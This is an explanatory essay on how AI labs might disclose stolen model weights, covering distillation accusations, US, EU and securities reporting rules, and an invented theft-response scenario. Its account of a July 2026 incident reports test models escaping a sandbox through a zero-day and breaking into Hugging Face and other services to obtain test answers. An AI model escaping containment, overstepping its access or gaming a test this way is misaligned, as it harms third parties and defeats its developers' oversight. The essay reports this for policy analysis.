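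Kratsios had alleged distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of another. In passages quoted by Asia Times, he wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection and were "jailbreaking" the models, or tricking them into ignoring their restrictions. Such campaigns query a model millions of times to build a dataset from its answers, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's summary of the memorandum, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, describes the same methods.

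The best evidence that Kratsios did not mean stolen weights is his remark that models developed this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". A thief with the weights would have the original model's full performance. Even the Washington Examiner's article included a version of this remark.

American politicians have encouraged the confusion by calling distillation theft. The day before the memo, a House committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would create a public list of those responsible for "model extraction attacks" and authorise sanctions against them. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month joint investigation. Their chairmen wrote that Beijing was "using stolen intelligence to close the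 gap", but they described the harvesting of American models' outputs through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. The committees also produced a classified annex, so officials may suspect more than they have said in public.

### How misuse and distillation differ from weight theft

Hackers who misuse a model usually do so through accounts on the developer's own service. The developer can examine their requests and close the accounts, and the model stays on computers the developer controls.

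Distillation usually goes through the same service. The rival's model acquires some of the original's abilities, but it isn't a copy, and the rival still has to pay for training. The developer can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts or giving them slightly worse answers.

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's service, so the developer cannot see what the thief does with the model, close the thief's account or correct a flaw in the copy. Bengio and colleagues point out that a thief could also remove the model's safeguards, and would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage companies to behave responsibly.

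These differences also affect what a company gains by disclosing. A lab that announces a distillation campaign can usually count the requests in its own logs and is seen as having caught a wrongdoer, but announcing a theft of weights means admitting that its security failed, perhaps without knowing how. The labs' recent openness about distillation is therefore a poor guide to whether they would disclose a theft of weights.

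### From silence to naming names

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the FBI or the public, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government and because he had taken no information about customers or partners.

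OpenAI's silence resembled that of most companies before 2010. Notification laws still concerned personal information, so OpenAI could treat the loss of technical secrets as a private matter. It also relied on its own judgement that no state was involved, although earlier victims had often found this hard to establish. The decision to stay silent angered some employees. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets.

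By late 2025 AI companies were much more willing to accuse outsiders. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. It said it had detected the campaign in mid-September, closed the accounts, told the affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

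Anthropic directly accused a state with high confidence, which Google had avoided doing in 2010. But Anthropic published little evidence for the accusation, and security researchers complained that its report contained no indicators of compromise. Defenders could learn from the report that such attacks were possible, but they could not use it to search their networks for the group, as they had been able to do with Mandiant's report on APT1.

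In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, all based in China, of generating 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Defense One, 2026). The same month OpenAI told members of the House China committee that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", including through new methods of concealment. The White House was more cautious. Kratsios named no companies in his April memo, though he singled out China at a time when it was narrowing the American lead in AI, according to an AP story carried by Michigan Public (2026).

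On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. In their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they wrote that the firms had bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among their developers, and had used "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that hide who is sending a request and from where.

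The agencies told AI companies to look for signs such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage. They also advised the companies to share their findings with each other and with cloud providers, because the distillers spread their requests across several services and a company that looked only at its own traffic could miss most of a campaign.

The agencies wrote that the campaigns had taken place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but they did not say that the government had ordered them.

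The agencies wrote in the advisory that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But they listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources, and those models came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek first released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The error makes the advisory less reliable on which Chinese model benefited from which American one, but it doesn't refute the main accusation, which Anthropic and OpenAI had already made from their own observations.

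Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks with the United States in July. In their advisory, the American agencies agreed that distillation was a legitimate technique but objected to the scale of the firms' distillation and to their evasion of restrictions. Distillation is not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

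Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the firms they named, so they had commercial reasons to make these accusations. Outsiders can't check the numbers without the labs' logs. Still, the labs had little reason to invent a weakness in their own services, and the government later supported them publicly.

### Hugging Face and OpenAI, July 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had done it.

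Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) explained how the intruder got in. Someone uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the software Hugging Face used to process datasets, which let the intruder run code on one of the company's machines. The intruder then took control of that machine, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved into several internal groups of computers over a weekend. An automated system of AI agents carried out the attack in many thousands of separate actions.

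Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion in the same week that it detected the breach, whereas Google had taken 29 days and The New York Times 97. Hugging Face had already told law enforcement. It said the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that it had found no tampering with the public models on its site. It advised users to replace their access tokens and promised to contact any customers or partners whose data the intruder had reached. It said it did not know which AI model had powered the attack.

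The company said it met an unexpected problem when it tried to analyse the intruder's commands with leading commercial models. Their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from Z.ai, one of the Chinese companies that the US agencies accused in September. Running GLM-5.2 on its own computers also kept the stolen credentials in its logs from leaving the company. A lab investigating its own breach could have its requests blocked in the same way if it relied on another company's model.

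On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents had run on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The company had been testing them on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The models had no direct internet access and could only install software packages through an internal server that fetched them from outside.

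The models found a zero-day in that server's software and used it to break out. They then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test and broke into its production database to get them. OpenAI wrote that its models had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal".

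OpenAI's attribution was unusually strong because the company was reporting on its own models and had nothing to gain by blaming itself. Hugging Face could not have reached this conclusion from the evidence on its own network. It had wrongly suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a downloadable model without restrictions.

OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally, but didn't say when. By the time the two companies spoke, Hugging Face had already stopped the intruder and begun its own investigation. James (2026), in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind the hack*, relayed a press report that OpenAI had waited ten days to tell Hugging Face. Either OpenAI knew before 16 July and left Hugging Face to search for the attacker and warn its users without this information, or it found out later and its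 monitoring had missed a serious escape for several days.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, wrote that OpenAI's first account also left open how hard the test environment had been to escape, what instructions the models had received, and whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before. Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, reported calls for more transparency and noted that the FBI had declined to comment.

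In an update on 28 July, OpenAI identified the flawed software as Artifactory, a week after announcing that it had reported the zero-day to the vendor. The unreleased model was a research prototype that OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted. The models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other online services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. The next day OpenAI announced that the research groups METR and Redwood Research would independently assess the models' behaviour and publish their findings.

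OpenAI did not name the four services. Reuters first reported that the agents had also breached Modal Labs, a New York cloud company, and Fortune (2026) confirmed the story. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Fortune that the agents had exploited a gap in code that a customer was running on Modal, and that Modal's own systems had no flaw. As in 2010, the public learned about another victim from journalists. OpenAI may have let Modal decide whether to disclose the breach, as Google did with the companies it contacted.

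The incident was not a weight theft. The models acted from inside OpenAI's network, and OpenAI did not report that anyone, including the models, had copied their weights elsewhere. OpenAI could therefore shut down the prototype and restrict access to it, which it could not have done with a stolen copy.

### Telling the government first

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government before the announcement. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods.

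The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. They promised to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. Other defenders could do the same without knowing the details of the weaknesses. Three days earlier, the NSA had urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to the standards.

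According to The Record, a security news site, confirmation also came from outside the companies. Britain's cybersecurity agency said the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. But people who used cryptography could not tell whether their systems were affected, and Bitcoin's price fell sharply.

This was a research discovery, not a breach, so the companies chose when to finish testing and when to speak. They also had a strong reason to keep the method secret, because anyone who learned it might be able to use it. A lab whose weights had been stolen would have less control over the timing, since the thief might reveal the theft first.

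### What the law requires

A lab's duties differ under the four sets of rules in the table. The second column covers a case in which somebody has copied the weights but has not yet used them to hurt anyone.

| Rule | Must the lab report the theft? | Who receives the report? | Deadline | What does the public learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Generally no | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Anonymised yearly summaries |
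| New York, RAISE Act | Generally no | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The office's yearly reports |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if the lab has signed | The European AI Office | 5 days for a first report | Nothing automatically |
| US securities rule | Yes, if the theft is material and the company's shares are publicly traded | Investors and the public | 4 business days after the company decides the theft is material | The nature, scope, timing and effects of the incident |

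#### The state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents". These include unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their exfiltration (copying them out), but only if this results in death or bodily injury. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it does not cover capable models trained with less computing.

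Arnold and Llerena found that New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents as California does. Three of the four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so it would not cover theft by a person. Under all three laws, a lab could discover that a foreign intelligence service had its best model and have no duty to report a critical safety incident.

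The injury requirement would complicate reporting even after someone had been harmed. A thief could run the model in secret for months and use it in another country. The lab would have to learn of the injury and connect it to its own model before it knew it had anything to report.

New York lawmakers first passed a broader rule. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act covered theft of weights if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the law that December, and the final version adopted California's narrower definition, with a much shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The law takes effect in January 2027.

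The Hugging Face intrusion showed that it can be unclear whether an incident fits even the category that doesn't require an injury. Arnold and Llerena thought it was arguable that OpenAI's models had deceived their developer, and that they had done so outside a test designed to provoke deception. They thought the hardest condition to satisfy was that the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, because the intrusion caused limited financial loss and no physical injury. OpenAI might therefore have had no duty to disclose it under these laws.

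A report would not have answered most of the open questions anyway. Arnold and Llerena wrote that the state laws require little more than the date of an incident and a short summary. California also exempts the reports from its public records law, and the yearly summaries its emergency office will publish from 2027 won't identify the companies. Under Illinois's SB 315, information also goes to the state, and Arnold and Llerena warned that findings about companies' internal use of AI could end up "locked away in a state agency in Illinois" when federal officials needed them.

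Arnold and Llerena proposed that states require companies to report model theft even when nobody has been hurt. They argued that governments need this information before mass harm occurs, and that a short report would be a small burden on a company. They acknowledged that asking for more could lead companies to test their models less rigorously, to avoid finding something reportable, or to worry that officials would leak their secrets. Their suggested remedies included confidentiality rules and a brief first notice, followed by a fuller report after the emergency. They noted that the present voluntary system penalises openness, because a company that offers information attracts more scrutiny than one that says nothing.

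SB 53 requires large developers to publish a description of how they protect the weights of unreleased models, and bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow it. A lab could keep quiet about a theft, but it would take a legal risk if it then assured the public that its protections had worked. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities.

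#### The European Union

The European rules come closest to requiring a prompt report of stolen weights. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to help companies comply, and companies that sign it must send a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. The Code explicitly includes the exfiltration of weights, whether an outsider copies them or the model copies itself.

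Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, but Meta refused. A company that hasn't signed still has to follow the AI Act, but the Act defines a serious incident by its harm to people, infrastructure, property, the environment or fundamental rights, so it could argue that a theft alone does not qualify.

The AI Office does not have to tell the public about the reports it receives. European officials may share confidential information with regulators in another country, but Arnold and Llerena point out that this first requires a confidentiality agreement with that country. The US government could therefore learn about a theft at an American lab later than the European Commission does, unless the lab told both.

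#### The securities rule

The SEC's July 2023 rule is the only one of the four that normally leads directly to public disclosure. Unlike the 2011 staff guidance, it sets a deadline. A company must decide without unreasonable delay whether an incident is material and, if so, disclose it within four business days of that decision. The company does not have to publish technical details that would hinder its response.

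The rule applies to companies with publicly traded shares, such as Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta, but not to privately held labs. Even a listed company might decide that a theft was not material. A single model could be a small part of a business as large as Alphabet's, yet its theft could matter greatly to national security.

A company can delay publication if the US attorney general finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the attorney general can extend it by up to another 30. In extraordinary circumstances involving national security, the attorney general can add up to 60 more, for a maximum of 120 days. After that, the company needs special permission from the SEC to delay further.

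Under the Justice Department's guidance on these delays, the danger must come from the announcement rather than the incident itself. A foreign state's theft of a powerful model would therefore not be enough by itself. The government would need a reason why telling the public would make matters worse, for example that the intruders were still in the network and would hide after an announcement.

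## What the precedents imply for a lab whose weights are stolen

Google's reasons for going public in 2010 apply only in part to a frontier lab whose weights are stolen. Google could rewrite its stolen code, look for other victims of the same intruders and threaten to leave China. A lab could do nothing to a stolen copy of its weights, might be the only victim, and would probably have little business in China to withdraw. It also might not know whether the thief had a complete copy.

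### Stolen code, tools and weights

The owner of stolen source code can limit the damage by fixing flaws a thief might find in it. Some companies plan for such a loss. After an intruder copied source code from Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, the company said its security did not depend on keeping the code secret, according to The Record's *GitHub incident allowed attacker to copy Okta's source code*. A lab that sells access to a closed model, however, depends on keeping its weights secret.

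| | Source code | Attack tools | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Google, 2009 | FireEye, 2020 | No confirmed case at a frontier lab |
| How the thief benefits | Studies the code for flaws or builds on it | Runs the tools against a target | Runs the model on suitable hardware |
| What the owner can do | Fix flaws and rewrite the code | Publish ways to detect the tools | Nothing that affects the copy |
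| What others can look for | Traces of the intruder | Traces of the intruder and of the tools | Traces of the intruder |
| Why the stolen property loses value | The owner changes the code | Defenders adopt the detection rules | Better models appear |

FireEye could publish rules for detecting its stolen tools, but an AI model used for hacking may leave nothing that identifies it. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Taiwanese government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Israeli security firm Dream studied the attack but could not determine which model the agents used. Hugging Face could not identify OpenAI's models from evidence on its own network either.

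A thief who steals a model's weights avoids most of the cost of the model. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who directs a security research centre at the US research organisation RAND, cited outside estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. He said that running a large language model usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens. The thief might still need to work out the model's exact architecture, but Nevo thought this was a small problem compared with training a model.

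Stolen weights lose value as better models appear. Nevo said this matters if the worry is economic or strategic competition, but much less if the worry is that somebody will use the model to do something terrible. A model that can help with a serious attack can still do so after its developer has released a better one.

In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee is more sceptical about what a thief would gain. He argues that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the computing hardware to match the original developer's prices. He also argues that a thief would learn little from the weights about how the developer trained the model. He sees more value in stealing an unreleased model, especially one that speeds up AI research.

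Labs often have unreleased models. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026, as Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. If an unreleased model were stolen, the lab would have to reveal that the model existed to explain the theft. Google did not have this problem because people already knew it had a password system.

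### Other possible victims

Google's private warnings in 2010 helped other companies look for the same intruders. A lab's warnings would be just as useful if the thief had also entered other labs. The lab could not know at first whether this had happened, but it should probably assume so, because frontier labs hold similar property and share some suppliers. A single flaw could let an intruder into several labs, as the altered SolarWinds update did with its customers.

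Banerjee says a thief might get only one chance, because labs would tighten their security after a theft, though he would not be surprised if thieves got many. If thieves do get only one chance, a patient thief has a reason to break into several labs before copying anything from any of them. Banerjee does not draw this inference himself.

Labs are poorly organised to warn each other. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 experts and found that existing channels were not designed to pass news of AI incidents between competing labs. A lab may therefore not learn how a competitor was attacked until an intruder uses the same method on it. Companies also worry that sharing information could breach competition law or expose them to lawsuits. The paper proposes an information-sharing centre for the AI industry, like those banks and energy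 companies already have.

Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security services to AI labs, and they disclose that some of their recommendations could increase its business. Their description of the gap is still plausible. A lab could partly fill the gap without a new institution by calling its competitors' heads of security.

### What the lab may not know

A lab might find signs that an intruder had reached its weights but not be able to tell whether the intruder had copied all of them. Investigators of the SolarWinds campaign established which networks the intruders had entered and that they had stolen a great deal of material. But Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that outsiders still did not fully know what that material contained, partly because governments keep such losses secret and companies play them down.

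If the thief offered the model to the public, the lab could probably recognise it. Banerjee suggests training a model to respond in a distinctive way to a secret phrase, which the developer could try on a suspicious copy. In 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. The French company Mistral acknowledged the model as its own, blamed an "overenthusiastic employee" of a customer, and jokingly asked for attribution. Mistral had shared the model fairly freely and did not treat the leak as a disaster. A state that stole a model for its own use would have no reason to upload it, so the lab might never get such confirmation.

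The lab might also be unsure whether the thief was an outsider. Nevo gave the example of a lab that is 98% confident that each of the 50 employees with access to the weights is trustworthy. If the employees' loyalties are independent, the chance that all 50 are trustworthy is about 36% (0.98^50). The lab would therefore have to consider insiders in its investigation and limit how many staff knew about the investigation.

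### Disclose the theft and name the state

A lab could announce the theft and accuse a government of ordering it. This would not undo the theft, but it could make the next one more damaging for the state behind it. Banerjee thinks a state would face diplomatic consequences if the world learned that it had stolen an American frontier model. Publicity can also help officials act, as Mandiant's report on APT1 may have done.

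Gekker and colleagues want the US government to commit in advance to consequences for weight theft, such as sanctions. They argue that without this commitment, other states may consider the risk of stealing weights acceptable. Their proposal supports disclosure, because officials could hardly impose sanctions for a theft that the lab was still hiding from the public. But it is addressed to the government, and does not itself say that a lab should make the accusation, which is an inference. The closest example of a lab doing so is Anthropic's accusation that a Chinese state-sponsored group misused Claude.

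A lab that accused China of stealing its weights would probably have less to lose than Google did, but it would also have less influence over Beijing. Google could threaten to withdraw a search engine with a substantial share of the Chinese market. Most American labs have little to withdraw, so any pressure would have to come from the US government. Large technology companies that also develop AI may have more to lose in China.

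The precedents do not show that naming a state stops the thief for long. APT1 was attacking American companies again within months of Mandiant's report. Gekker and colleagues write that the US government can usually identify who carried out a major cyber operation but has more trouble proving it publicly. A lab would have less evidence than the government.

The intrusion at Hugging Face is a strong argument against naming a state early. OpenAI's own models were responsible, but an investigator might reasonably have suspected a foreign intelligence service.

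A lab might also prefer to blame a state because this would make its security look less negligent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting their weights against criminal gangs and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. A lab that made this commitment would break it by losing its weights to a criminal gang, but not by losing them to a foreign intelligence service. Outsiders would therefore have good reason to ask the lab for evidence that a state was responsible.

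Even good evidence may not tie a theft to a particular government agency. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized internet domains belonging to a hacking operation that had run since 2018 and worked for a company in Nanjing. Lee reports that the company's clients included the Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army. Tracing a theft to such a contractor would not by itself show whether a client ordered it or which one did.

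### Tell the government first and the public later

Many writers on AI security want labs to report serious incidents to the government quickly. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a 24-hour deadline. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a set of claims about why the model was safe to release. Any event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident. A theft of the weights would presumably count if one of the claims depended on the developer's control of the model. But the proposal might not cover the theft of an unreleased model, because the developer might not have written a case for it yet.

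Arnold and Llerena, who want states to require reports of model theft before anyone is hurt, also argue that the government should be able to warn vulnerable companies and the public. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, include incident reporting in all three compliance schemes they outline. They also describe a voluntary arrangement in which companies and the government share intelligence. They expect it to improve security less, though it would also burden companies less.

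At least one lab, Google DeepMind, has made a related commitment. Its safety framework says it aims to inform the authorities if a model's abilities pose a serious and uncontrolled risk to public safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored this part of the framework 50% because of vague words such as "may" and "aim to". The commitment also depends on the model's abilities, so a theft alone would not trigger it.

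The practical argument for going to the government is that, unlike a lab, it can compare the intrusion with classified intelligence, compel other companies to hand over records, and warn organisations the lab does not know are at risk. FireEye's early visit to the NSA is the best precedent for going to the government first.

The government would also need to know what the stolen model could do. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, warns that American leaders might learn about a powerful internal model only after China had stolen it. It adds that a theft could affect the US-China race, because Chinese developers could distil the stolen model into smaller, cheaper ones to get around American controls on chip exports.

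Google's experience in 2010 is the main precedent against relying on the government to announce a theft, because American officials chose not to publicise the intrusions. They might make the same choice about stolen weights, and a privately held lab has no legal deadline for telling the public, so a delay could easily become permanent. A lab can reduce this risk by telling officials when it intends to publish and asking them to give specific reasons for any delay.

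### Disclose without naming anyone

A lab could announce the theft without saying who did it. Hugging Face did this after its intrusion in July 2026. Fireworks did something similar that autumn, describing a well-known, financially motivated criminal group without naming it, as Greig reported. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the AI-run attack on its government agencies but did not name a source. None of them has made a general argument for this approach, so the reasoning here is inferred from what they did.

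Other organisations can use most of a disclosure without knowing who the intruder was. They need to know how he got in, which servers he used and what he took. The lab can publish these facts as it confirms them, while attribution may take months. OpenAI said it had released preliminary findings about the Hugging Face intrusion "to help defenders understand what happened", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

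The lab could not stop other people from guessing who was responsible. When the White House complained about distillation, some accounts described it as hacking. If the lab announced the theft of a frontier model, politicians and journalists would almost certainly blame China within hours. The lab could say it did not know who did it, but many people would take this as diplomatic caution, as they did with Google's wording in 2010.

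Early disclosures also contain mistakes, whether or not they name a culprit. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had to revise its post to clarify that nobody had compromised the infrastructure of Modal, a cloud company. The intruder had used an unsecured program that a Modal customer was running there. A lab that publishes early should plan to correct its mistakes quickly, which Microsoft failed to do in the case of its stolen signing key.

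### Stay silent

OpenAI is the best-known lab to have kept quiet about stolen technical secrets. Its executives told neither the FBI nor the public about the 2023 breach, because they did not think a foreign government was involved.

A stronger argument for silence applies to weights, though it is an inference and not OpenAI's reasoning. The public cannot install a fix for a stolen model, so an announcement might do little to protect anyone. It could also help a thief who wanted to sell the model, by confirming that his copy was genuine. Banerjee suggests that some states might pay $100 million or more for a frontier model, though he doubts that stolen weights are worth that much while freely available models are only a few months behind. An announcement would also show other thieves that the lab's defences could fail.

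These arguments support delaying a public announcement, but they do not justify keeping the theft from the government or other labs, which could act on the information privately. Without a warning, other labs would remain exposed to the same intruder.

A theft is also hard to keep secret. Journalists eventually revealed OpenAI's breach, and DuPont's came out through stolen emails. A lab exposed this way would have to explain both the theft and its decision to hide it.

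*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents and corporate disclosures, quotes an annual report from January 2026 warning investors that source code and model weights could be compromised. Under the SEC staff's 2011 guidance, a listed company should probably not repeat such a warning unchanged after a material theft of its weights.

### An invented example

A lab does not have to stick to one course. The following invented case shows how the right decisions might change over a month.

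On day 0, a privately held lab in California finds that an engineer's account was used over the weekend to open every file of an unreleased model, while the engineer was on holiday. The model is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The lab's logs show 700 gigabytes going to a rented server at an American cloud company, but six hours of logs are missing. The lab has signed the EU's Code of Practice.

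The lab can't tell from the size of the transfer whether the thief has the whole model. An exact copy would take up 2,000 gigabytes, because the model has one trillion weights and the lab stores each in two bytes. The logged transfer was only 35% of that, or about 700 gigabytes. But the thief could have rounded each weight to half a byte before sending it, which would shrink the whole model to 500 gigabytes and usually preserve most of its abilities. He could also have sent the rest during the missing six hours.

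| | Day 1 | Day 5 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to notify | The cloud company and other labs' heads of security | Two affected customers and the maker of the flawed software | The same customers, with the final findings |
| What to report confidentially | A short notice to the FBI and CISA, with a summary of the model's abilities | A first report to the European AI Office, and fuller test results to US agencies | A full account, including how the lab protects its weights |
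| What to publish | Nothing | Nothing, but have a statement ready | The theft, the model's main abilities, indicators of compromise and what remains unknown |
| What attribution the evidence supports | None | None | Country of origin |

On day 1, the lab first asks the cloud company to preserve the rented server and its records, because the company may still have the stolen weights or records of where they went next. Investigators lost track of Google's stolen code at the hosting company Rackspace. The FBI seeks a court order to examine the server and records. The lab also gives other labs the server's address so that they can search their own logs. It does not need to tell them yet what the intruder took.

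The lab avoids its normal email, which the intruder may be able to read. It publishes nothing, because an announcement could tip off an intruder who still has another way into the network.

The lab's notice to the government should cover the model as well as the break-in. Google DeepMind's framework lists useful details to include, including the model's relevant characteristics, the results of safety tests and the developer's plans for reducing the risk. The notice can be short, because officials mainly need to know that someone may have a model that is very good at finding software flaws.

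By day 5, the investigation has moved quickly because the lab is using AI to read its logs. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct an attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The lab now knows that the intruder got in through a zero-day in a monitoring program and also opened two customers' files. Another lab has found the same rented server in its own logs and is still removing the intruder.

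The lab tells the two customers immediately, even though it cannot yet say what the intruder copied from their files. Fireworks also informed customers in stages. The software company Notion heard about the breach on 2 November and learned four days later that the intruders might have reached customer data. The first notice gave Notion time to disconnect its systems from Fireworks.

Reporting the zero-day needs more care. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that China requires organisations with any presence there to report software flaws to the government, which passes them to its hackers. If the maker of the monitoring program has a Chinese office, the lab should ask CISA how to report the flaw to the company safely.

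Under the Code of Practice, the lab's first report to the European AI Office is due by day 5. The lab has no duty to report the theft to California as a critical safety incident because nobody has been hurt. It delays publication until the other lab has removed the intruder. Some staff suspect China because the intruder worked during Chinese office hours, but that evidence is too weak to support any public attribution. The lab gives the FBI the intruder's working hours without drawing a conclusion from them.

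**Day 30.** Both labs have removed the intruder. The first lab has found traces on its own machines of a program that rounded the weights, so the thief probably has a working copy. The cloud company's records show that the operators of the rented server repeatedly logged in from one Chinese city and sent the files there. They used many addresses over several months, and the second lab's records show the same pattern. An outside security firm has checked the findings, as CrowdStrike did for OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion.

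This evidence supports saying that the theft originated in China, but not that the Chinese government ordered it. American officials tell the lab privately that they are confident a state agency was responsible, but they will not release their evidence. The lab should leave that accusation to the officials, because the lab could not defend it if China denied it.

In its announcement, the lab says that somebody probably has a working copy of the model and explains which parts of this conclusion are uncertain. It warns that the copy can find software flaws quickly and urges organisations to install security updates sooner than usual. It includes the addresses and file fingerprints that others need to search for the intruder. It leaves out how it controls its employees' access to the weights. Delaney and colleagues recommend giving those details only to regulators because a malicious insider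 could use them.

Two events would have justified publishing earlier. If the thief had posted the weights online, the lab would have had no secret left to protect, and anyone could have used the model. If a journalist had learned of the theft, the lab could have released its prepared statement that day instead of issuing a denial it would later have to withdraw.
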